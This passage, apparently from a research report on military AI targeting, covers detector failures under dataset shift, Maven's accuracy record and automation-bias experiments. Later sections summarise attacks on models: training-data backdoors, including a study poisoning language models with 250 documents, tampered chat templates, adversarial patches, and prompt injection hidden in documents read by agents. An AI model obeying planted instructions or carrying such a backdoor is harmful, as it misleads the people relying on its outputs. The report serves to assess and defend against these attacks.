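The network in the "background only" column was trained on images without vehicles, so its score measures how much information the ground contains. Earlier work suggests that networks trained on whole images also use that information. Shaya cites an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images of a classifier trained on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Part of that fall may have occurred because the blanked images looked unlike anything in the training data.

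The new scenes give cleaner evidence. A network that scored 96.8 per cent on the two simple scenes it had trained on scored 22.8 per cent on three cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised the score to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the network's errors. This recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the fall must have other causes or come from ground that Shaya's mask left visible. The mask keeps a square 80 pixels wide, and the median vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two thirds of a typical "vehicle only" square is still ground.

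A model pretrained on radar images did no better. SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images before Shaya trained it on these vehicles, while the first network had started from ordinary photographs. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than the first network. The two scored almost the same on whole images from familiar scenes, so the usual benchmark would not have revealed SARATR-X's greater reliance on the background. In new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent. Shaya warns against reading much into that ranking, because the official benchmark puts the two networks in the opposite order.

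Even the scores on familiar scenes probably overstate the networks' accuracy. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and the official ATRNet-STAR split assigns images to training and testing at random. Many test images therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set.

Shaya also varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down, while keeping the vehicles and the number of training images the same. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

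### Aerial photographs from new regions and seasons

Detectors that work on ordinary aerial photographs have the same difficulty. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list what changes from one region to another: road networks, building layouts, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle. Changes over time can also be enough to reduce accuracy. In *Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts* (2025), a detector of very small objects had a mean average precision of 0.888 on its main test set, but it scored lower on images from other dates because algae had spread and the water level had changed. Mean average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, and a perfect score is 1.

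Benchmarks often don't test models on unfamiliar data. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), which covers software that marks shadows in overhead images, reports that the newest methods score within about a point of one another on a standard dataset, but that no existing overhead dataset sets aside whole regions for testing. A developer could therefore keep improving a detector without learning whether it works in another country. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, scores each detector both on images like its training data and on images that differ from it, so the loss in performance can at least be measured.

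Finding out why a model performs worse on unfamiliar data is harder than measuring the drop. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that existing datasets mix differences in place with differences in time, and argues for measuring each factor separately. Separate measurements could help an army choose a remedy. If snow is the problem, it needs winter images, and if the camera angle is the problem, it can fly the drone differently.

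There is little evidence on whether the broader training of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, helps them with military-style images, and it is so far unfavourable. Shaya tested the general model CLIP and a radar version, SARCLIP, on MSTAR without further training, and both performed well below specially trained networks. Fang and colleagues' method beat "open-set" detectors, which include models that search for objects named in a text prompt, by more than 50 per cent. Neither comparison included the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

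### Why confidence can stay high

In many classifiers, the way the confidence score is calculated tends to keep it from falling when accuracy falls. If the score did fall, the loss of accuracy would matter less, because an operator could ignore low-scoring predictions.

The network first produces a raw number for each label it has. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so that the scores add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Suppose a model has only the labels "tank", "truck" and "launcher", and produces raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for a picture of a bulldozer. The powers are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the score for "tank" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 0.94. The calculation compares the labels with one another but doesn't check whether the object resembles any of them.

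A model is *well calibrated* if its scores match its success rate, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.9 are right. Developers can adjust the scores to achieve this on a test set, but how well the adjustment works in the field depends on how closely field data resemble the test set. The underlying problem, according to the National Academies' report, is that models cannot robustly detect that an input lies outside their training data.

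Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program had first worked with a sensor that viewed its target, one surface-to-surface missile, from the side and above. Testers then switched it to another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but, Simpson said, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

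Simpson did not say how many images were used, and his phrase could mean either that the confidence scores averaged about 0.9 or that they were high in nine cases out of ten. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell which change caused the fall in accuracy. A fall of that size is believable, because in Shaya's results a change of angle alone reduced accuracy to a similar level.

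Another of Shaya's experiments tested how gaps in a model's training images affect its errors. Thirty vehicle types had training images at both a shallow and a steep angle, while ten had only shallow images. Shaya then tested all forty at the steep angle. With a 45-degree gap between the two angles, the network recognised the ten incomplete types 9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.4 per cent when no type had steep training images, so adding them for thirty types made recognition of the other ten worse. The network mislabelled 89.5 per cent of the images of the incomplete types as one of the thirty complete types, whereas even guessing across all forty would have produced 75 per cent. It had apparently learned to associate the steep view itself with those thirty. Shaya calls these misidentifications "confident", although the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores.

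An army would probably have complete data on vehicles it has imaged for years and incomplete data on the enemy's newest equipment. The model would score well on most vehicles at that angle, so its users would have little reason to suspect a gap.

### Maven's record

Most published performance figures for a working military AI system concern Maven, and many come from a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The first models went to Somalia in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of their detections were wrong and that the special operators at first disconnected the software. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle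 instead of yellow ground.

In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so staff could not use them to assess damage.

The most widely quoted figures appeared in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times's account of that report, Pentagon data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are now more than two years old, and they do not separate missed objects from wrong labels, which have very different consequences on a battlefield.

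Comparing the models with human analysts is difficult. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to test its models because it had no baseline for human performance, and that its members thought the comparison unfair because software can search areas no human could cover. Speed also matters in the comparison. In one episode from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike, while Maven found him in under a second on the same video.

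No newer accuracy rate is public. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but that judgement covers the whole platform, including its speed and features, so it provides little evidence about the vision models. Manson's reporting from 2026 is less positive. She told The Wire China that models for recognising Chinese ships were still less accurate than anyone wanted, despite an enormous collection effort, and that a drop of spray on a drone boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated, partly because it was difficult to fit the models to many kinds of drone.

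### Rare targets and false alarms

According to the review of Manson's book, long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 false detections. A detector can produce this many false alarms and still look excellent in a test, because real targets are rare.

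Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It gives 45 true alarms (0.9 × 50) and 199 false ones (0.02 × 9,950), so only 45 of the 244 alarms, or about 18 per cent, are correct.

On a test set of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other objects, the same detector gives 4,500 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms are right. This share is higher than in the field because launchers are a hundred times more common in the test set and there are fewer harmless objects to set off false alarms. The share of all objects labelled correctly is also a poor measure. In the field, the detector labels 98 per cent of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would get 99.5 per cent right.

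MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR are even further from field conditions. Every image in them contains a vehicle, so testing on them cannot show whether a classifier would mistake a barn for a vehicle.

Finding all 50 launchers would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 18 to 20 per cent. With detection unchanged, the army would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.45 per cent for half the alarms to be right. A shift in the data can lower the share. If snow reduced detection to 60 per cent and raised the false alarm rate to 6 per cent, the army would get 30 true alarms and 597 false ones, and fewer than one in twenty would be right.

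Whether it is good enough for 18 per cent of alarms to be correct depends on how the alarms are used. They help an analyst a great deal by cutting the number of objects to check from 10,000 to 244, as long as the analyst examines each one properly. A weapon that fired at every alarm would hit 199 wrong objects.

### Data that nobody has

Some data is missing because nobody kept it. When the Maven team tried to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after each mission. The team also had access to several years of old drone video but could not fit it into current systems.

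Data can also be missing because of the outcome being studied. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald estimated how vulnerable aircraft were from the damage on those that returned. Hits in the most dangerous places were rare in his data because the aircraft that took them had crashed. Statisticians call this *survivorship bias*, and software that predicts mechanical faults can have the same bias.

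In a hypothetical helicopter fleet, 50 flights show unusual gearbox vibration. Forty land, and mechanics find a damaged gearbox in four. The other ten crash at sea, and their records are lost. A model trained on the workshop's records would put the risk of a gearbox fault at 10 per cent (4 in 40). If gearbox failure caused all ten crashes, the true figure is 28 per cent (14 in 50). Adding more records from helicopters that landed would increase the model's confidence without correcting the error. If the army instead recorded the lost aircraft as cases with an unknown cause, it would know that the risk lies between 8 per cent (4 in 50) and 28 per cent, and could decide whether to ground the fleet while it searched for the wreckage.

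Targeting models can develop the same bias after they enter service. If an army retrains its model on detections that operators confirmed, the new training set leaves out the tanks the model missed, and the model gets better at finding the kinds of tanks it could already find.

### Wider data, retraining and abstention

Collecting more varied training data helps, up to a point. Fang and colleagues used generative AI to produce labelled aerial images for training. Their detectors outperformed detectors trained only on the original region by 4 to 23 per cent, depending on the test. Real images are expensive because a single Maven model might need 10,000, each with an accurate label. Variety can also reduce accuracy if the total number of images stays fixed. In Shaya's tests, a network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45 degrees. A network trained on the same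 number of images, split between 15 and 30 degrees, scored 64 per cent because it had fewer images from the more useful angle. An army with a limited budget therefore does better to collect images close to the conditions it expects, which requires a good forecast of where and how it will fight.

Retraining can adapt models to conditions nobody forecast. In early 2022, American staff gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain their models, sometimes overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. But the invasion had begun in February, and Manson stresses that an army wants speed most in the opening days of a war. The Americans also had the advantage of photographing a long column of tanks on an open road while not under fire.

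A third approach is to let the model *abstain*, or pass an image to a person instead of labelling it. It usually abstains when its score is low. This helps with difficult images of familiar kinds, but it fails when unfamiliar images get high scores. If the Air Force program's scores really were around 0.9, a rule that referred everything below 0.8 to an analyst would have missed most of its errors.

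Shaya proposes a rule that ignores the score and does not require a better network. Software would compare the radar's angle, which is always recorded, with that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. Shaya has not tested the rule, and the number of images it would send to analysts depends on how full the library is. The rule would also catch only changes that the sensor records, so it would miss snow on the target. It would also miss a type of vehicle that is not in the library, because the software would have no entry to compare it with. In the invented army's case, the rule would not have referred the bulldozer to an analyst if the radar's angle had matched that of a library image of a tank.

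## Experiments on deliberate attacks against models

Snow and unfamiliar camera angles mislead a model by accident. An enemy can also deliberately find and produce inputs that mislead it, or tamper with the model before the army receives it. Researchers have done both many times in the laboratory, but they disagree about how much of this would work in a war. The evidence varies with where the attack enters the system.

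*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the classification of attacks used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. *Data poisoning* corrupts a model's training data so that the model later makes errors. An *evasion attack* alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. For models that generate text, NIST adds attacks through the supply chain and through instructions planted in text the model processes.

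MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is rated "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if real attackers have used it. The ratings below come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

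| Where the attack enters | What the attacker needs | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to add or alter examples or labels | Realized |
| Model supply chain | Control of a file, package or tool that developers use | Realized for models, data and software; Feasible for hardware |
| Live sensor input | Access to the scene the sensor observes | Demonstrated |
| Text a language model reads | A document that will reach the model | Demonstrated |

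The catalogue covers every kind of organisation, so an attack on a company's chatbot can give a technique the top rating, which is weak evidence of the risk to a tank detector. The catalogue would also omit any attack on a military system that was kept secret.

### Training data

Anyone who can change some of the training examples can change what the model learns. Random wrong labels lower overall accuracy, which a fair test may reveal. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so it is harder to find. Suppose a hostile labeller draws boxes around the tanks in the training images but skips every tank with a certain marking on its roof. The model may learn that the marking means "no tank", and its test score will not change if no test image contains the marking.

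The attacker must influence the data and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. MITRE notes that organisations building private datasets often hire outside labelling services, whose labels an attacker could alter.

The best experiment on backdoors comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained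 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not dilute the effect. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained existing models further to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

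Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers do before release. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They also did not test whether 250 documents could teach a more complicated behaviour, such as leaving one country's launchers out of a summary. They chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

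The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply to image models. If an army trains a vehicle detector on 10,000 images, 250 poisoned images would make up 2.5 per cent of the set, and an inspector who checked 200 images at random would expect to find five. In the largest language-model training set, an inspector would have to read about a billion tokens to find one poisoned document.

### The model supply chain

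Most developers download a model that someone else trained, retrain it on their own data and run it with software from other sources. An attacker who controls the original model or the software does not need to tamper with the army's own data. Some of these attacks do not involve machine learning. Certain kinds of model file can run code when a user opens them, so a file can carry ordinary malware while the model inside still recognises tanks correctly.

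In July 2026 MITRE added a less obvious technique, rated Demonstrated, in which an attacker rewrites the template that puts each request into the form a language model reads. Some files package this template with the model. The rewritten template can add hidden instructions to every request without changing the model's parameters, so an army that checked only the parameters would miss the attack.

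Getting such a file into a classified network is difficult, but at least 21 companies contributed to the 18th Airborne Corps' version of Maven, and an attacker needs to compromise only one supplier whose work the others trust. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that once attackers have access to a network, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI components are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics publish. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. The experiments behind these judgements show what a compromised file can do, but they do not measure how often one would get through a military supplier's checks.

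### Live sensor input

An evasion attack requires no access to the model's files or its training data. It works because a model adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose a simplified model computes a raw score for "tank" from 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds the results. Changing each pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard for a person to see. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score moves by about 0.02. If every change is in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by 2 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02).

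Shifting a model's raw numbers by 2 can be enough to change its answer. For example, raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "launcher" produce a score of 0.94 for "tank". If an attacker lowers the raw number for "tank" by 2 and raises the one for "truck" by 2, the score for "tank" drops to 0.26 and "truck" gets the highest score, 0.71. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

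An attacker with a full copy of a model can calculate which changes to an input will fool it, which researchers call a white-box attack. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute and hope that the same changes fool both models, which is a black-box attack. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much having the copy helps. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten everyday categories, which it did with 73 per cent accuracy.

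| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy did little to protect this model. It might protect a military model better, because the attacker's substitute model in this test was trained on photographs much like the defender's, and a real attacker may have no comparable images. The attacker in this test could also change every pixel, which no one can do from outside the defender's camera.

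### Printed patches on real vehicles

In practice, the attack uses a patch, a printed pattern designed to make a detector miss whatever is under or beside it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested patches on cars. They assumed a white-box attacker and designed the patches digitally, using pictures of the street and car park where they would later try them. Some patches covered most of a car's roof, and others were strips laid on the ground around it. The researchers filmed three cars from a balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, and measured the fall in the detector's confidence that an object was present.

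| Patch and place | Random pattern, added digitally | Designed patch, added digitally | Designed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
| Strips, side street | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The ground strips worked best in digital images but lost much of their effect outdoors. Roof patches lost none of their effect overall in the side street, but in the car park the result depended on the car. The researchers did not print any random patterns, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof.

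A patch that lowers the detector's confidence score hides a car only if the score falls below the detection threshold. If a car scored 0.9 before the attack, a 25 per cent fall leaves 0.675, so the car still appears on the screen at a threshold of 0.5 but disappears at 0.8. An army that raises its threshold to reduce false alarms therefore makes it easier for the enemy to hide a car with a weak patch.

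Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of the side-street experiment and also reported mean average precision. Designed roof patches cut it from 56 to 6 per cent and random ones cut it to 20 per cent, so covering the roof accounted for most of the drop. Simulated bad weather alone cut it to 34 per cent. In every comparison, patches designed to allow for weather lowered mean average precision more than patches that were not, so Woo and Lee's conclusion that allowing for weather does not help the attacker holds only for the confidence scores. Their figures for printed patches are identical to Du and colleagues', so the paper does not provide a second field trial.

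The attacks were less successful in RAND's own field trial. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patches against three detectors, again with full knowledge of each. The patches reduced detection almost to zero when added digitally. On the real Jeep, they disrupted the detectors at low altitude, for instance by making one vehicle look like two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". Members of the RAND team wrote that paper, so it is not independent evidence, and its wording is stronger than the results in the RAND report.

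Du and colleagues' patches worked at 130 and 200 feet, above the height at which RAND's failed. The two results are compatible because a patch's effect on a detector depends on its size in pixels, not on altitude itself. With the same camera, a patch that is 40 pixels wide at 100 feet is 10 pixels wide at 400. Du and colleagues also fitted their patches to particular places, while RAND's had to work along a whole route. RAND's detectors were themselves unreliable in the desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

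Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding an object from a distant military sensor might take a patch the size of a football field. That seems right for wide images in which a vehicle is a few pixels across. The estimate is less convincing for a targeting camera with a powerful lens, because a lens that shows a tank clearly can also show a patch painted on its roof.

They also calculate that a patch which fooled a detector in 99 per cent of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track the vehicle. This assumes 30 frames a second and, as they acknowledge, independent errors. Successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Its failures would tend to cluster, perhaps when the drone changed its angle, and the tank might stay hidden for much longer between clusters.

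By contrast, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports strong effects from printed patches at several angles and distances. The trials used scale-model aircraft, so the cameras were much closer than they would be in war.

### Radar and sound

RAND tested other sensors, mostly in simulation. Metal reflectors about a foot wide show up as bright spots on radar images. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to the centre of vehicles, a detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its precision back to 56 per cent, so a defender who notices the reflectors can cancel most of their benefit to the attacker. A bright spot in an empty field also attracts attention.

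RAND compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones on intercepted speech. A program that identified speakers was right 82 per cent of the time. The sophisticated attack, which added calculated noise, reduced this to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The sophisticated attack was at a disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software. Still, an enemy has little reason to use it if static works better.

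### Text that a language model reads

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection* exploits this by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the model reads for someone else. If the invented army's language model summarises intercepted messages and web pages, the enemy can plant a sentence in one of them telling the model to leave out a tank company. The enemy needs neither a copy of the model nor access to the network, as long as the document reaches the model.

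Andy Zou and colleagues reported a large public test in July 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions into 22 AI agents, which are models that can use other software as well as write. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about four times in five. The count includes instructions that participants typed in directly, so the rate for hidden instructions alone may differ.

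Hidden attacks have also worked on a commercial product. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but general defences have done badly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of these had reported almost no successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their methods to each defence and, against most of them, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

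*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the ATLAS catalogue has expanded its coverage of agents and language models and is now published monthly. The July 2026 edition rates poisoned agent tools as Realized, citing a malicious tool that sent users' private data to an attacker, while indirect prompt injection remains rated as Demonstrated.

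A military summariser that cannot send messages or operate other software gives an attacker fewer ways to do harm than an office assistant does. It can still omit a sentence, and a commander who reads only the summary would not know anything was missing.

### Does RAND's conclusion still hold?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. An attacker needs a lot of information, cannot control the enemy drone's viewing angle, and usually has a cheaper option, such as a camouflage net, which hides a tank from people as well as from software. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had reported only their best examples.

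Later work mostly supports RAND's conclusions about printed patches. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* agrees that attacks in academic papers may fail in real situations. Four years after RAND's report, MITRE still does not rate access through the physical environment as Realized. This support is fairly weak because few researchers can afford field trials and armies do not publish theirs.

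The conclusion should not be extended to other attacks, because RAND deliberately left out decoys and anything delivered through a hacked network, and did not study language models. Hidden text in a digital document avoids the main difficulty RAND found with patches, which is that distance, weather and camera angle make them less effective in the field than in the laboratory. The attacker still has to get the model to read the document, but the words usually reach it exactly as written.

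### What defences cost

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Its teams developed defences and common tools for testing them. The tools may have been more useful than the defences, because inventors of defences tend to test them against attacks that are too weak. The tools included a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

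The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers add images altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training set. In a 2017 experiment on the same ten categories of photograph that RAND later used, Aleksander Madry and colleagues raised a network's accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Later methods have improved both figures without removing the trade-off.

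Whether hardening a detector is worth the lower detection rate on unpatched targets depends on how often the enemy uses patches. Suppose an area contains 50 launchers. An ordinary detector finds 45 of them if none carry patches and 5 if all do. A hardened detector finds 41 and 23. If a share *q* of the launchers carry patches, the ordinary detector finds 45 − 40*q* on average and the hardened one 41 − 18*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.18. If fewer than about 18 per cent of launchers carry working patches, the ordinary detector finds more launchers on average.

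Some defences reduce accuracy even under attack. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. Splitting the training data among three models left each with 10 to 12 per cent accuracy under a black-box attack, instead of 18 per cent. Scrambling the images before they were fed to the model made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20 per cent.

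Protecting agents can also reduce their performance. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, prevents untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. That is a modest loss, but the design does not ensure that an agent's summary of a document is true, so it would not protect the commander reading about the tank company.

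*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that organisations can often manage the risk through the design of the surrounding system and its procedures, even if the model stays vulnerable. Testing that argument requires attacks on whole systems, which DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to carry out. Announced in 2025, SABER is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions, using methods that include poisoning and patches. Its results would be better evidence than most of the experiments above, but the Pentagon is likely to keep the most informative results secret.

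### Several sensors and a human reviewer

The effect of an attack on a whole targeting chain depends on how the chain combines its sensors, so it cannot be read from a laboratory success rate against one model. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect a launcher 80 per cent of the time, independently, and an adversarial patch cuts the camera's rate to 20 per cent. If the fusion software reports a launcher whenever any one of the three detects it, the chance of a report falls only from 99 to 97 per cent. If two must agree, it falls from 90 to 70 per cent. But if the radar looks only where the camera has already found something, the chance cannot exceed 20 per cent. A test of the camera alone would not show which of these effects the patch would have.

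Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, because a patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar. They also warn against simple voting, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify the woman correctly as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car failed without being attacked, because of how its software combined the sensors. No experiment on a single model would have tested this.

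Human review helps mainly against false detections. If a poisoned model labels a bus "launcher", an analyst who looks at the picture may reject the label. In RAND's hypothetical operation, as in many real ones, analysts have time to examine only a small part of the footage, so they review what the software has flagged and do not see the tanks it misses. RAND says that discovering an attack that causes such misses depends partly on luck and on how often someone makes spot checks. If one in every 1,000 frames marked "empty" contains a tank, an analyst who checks 500 of them at random has about a 39 per cent chance of getting a frame with a tank in it, and must then notice the tank without a box drawn around it.

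## Experiments and surveys on the people who use the systems

Armed forces often answer worries about machine error by pointing to the person who reviews the output. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans make the final strike decisions, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Just Security says that many approaches to governing military AI assume human control is a meaningful safeguard. Researchers can test part of that assumption by giving people wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they follow it.

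### Automation bias and undue distrust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to commit an error of commission, such as confirming a bulldozer as a tank because the software labeled it one, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a real tank because the software drew no box around it. *Undue distrust*, which researchers call algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to disasters. Patriot missile crews relied on a wrong identification in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

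Taking a machine's advice is often sensible, so a reviewer is useful only if he can tell good advice from bad. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 6 of the wrong targets and 9 of the right ones cuts the wrong strikes from 10 to 4 but misses 9 valid targets. Rejecting 15 targets at random would stop only 1.5 wrong strikes on average.

### The aircraft experiment

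Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

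Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those nearer the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but the analysis combines shorter time limits and poorer visibility in one measure, so it cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

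These figures are weak evidence of automation bias, because switching to a right answer is an improvement. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, so they had good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers would perform this task much as the public does, but their later work with cadets suggests otherwise.

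*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on chatbots in museums, summarises an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues in which people trusted AI too much when deciding whether to kill suspected enemies. The killings were simulated, and the stakes in most such research are also imaginary.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

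| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
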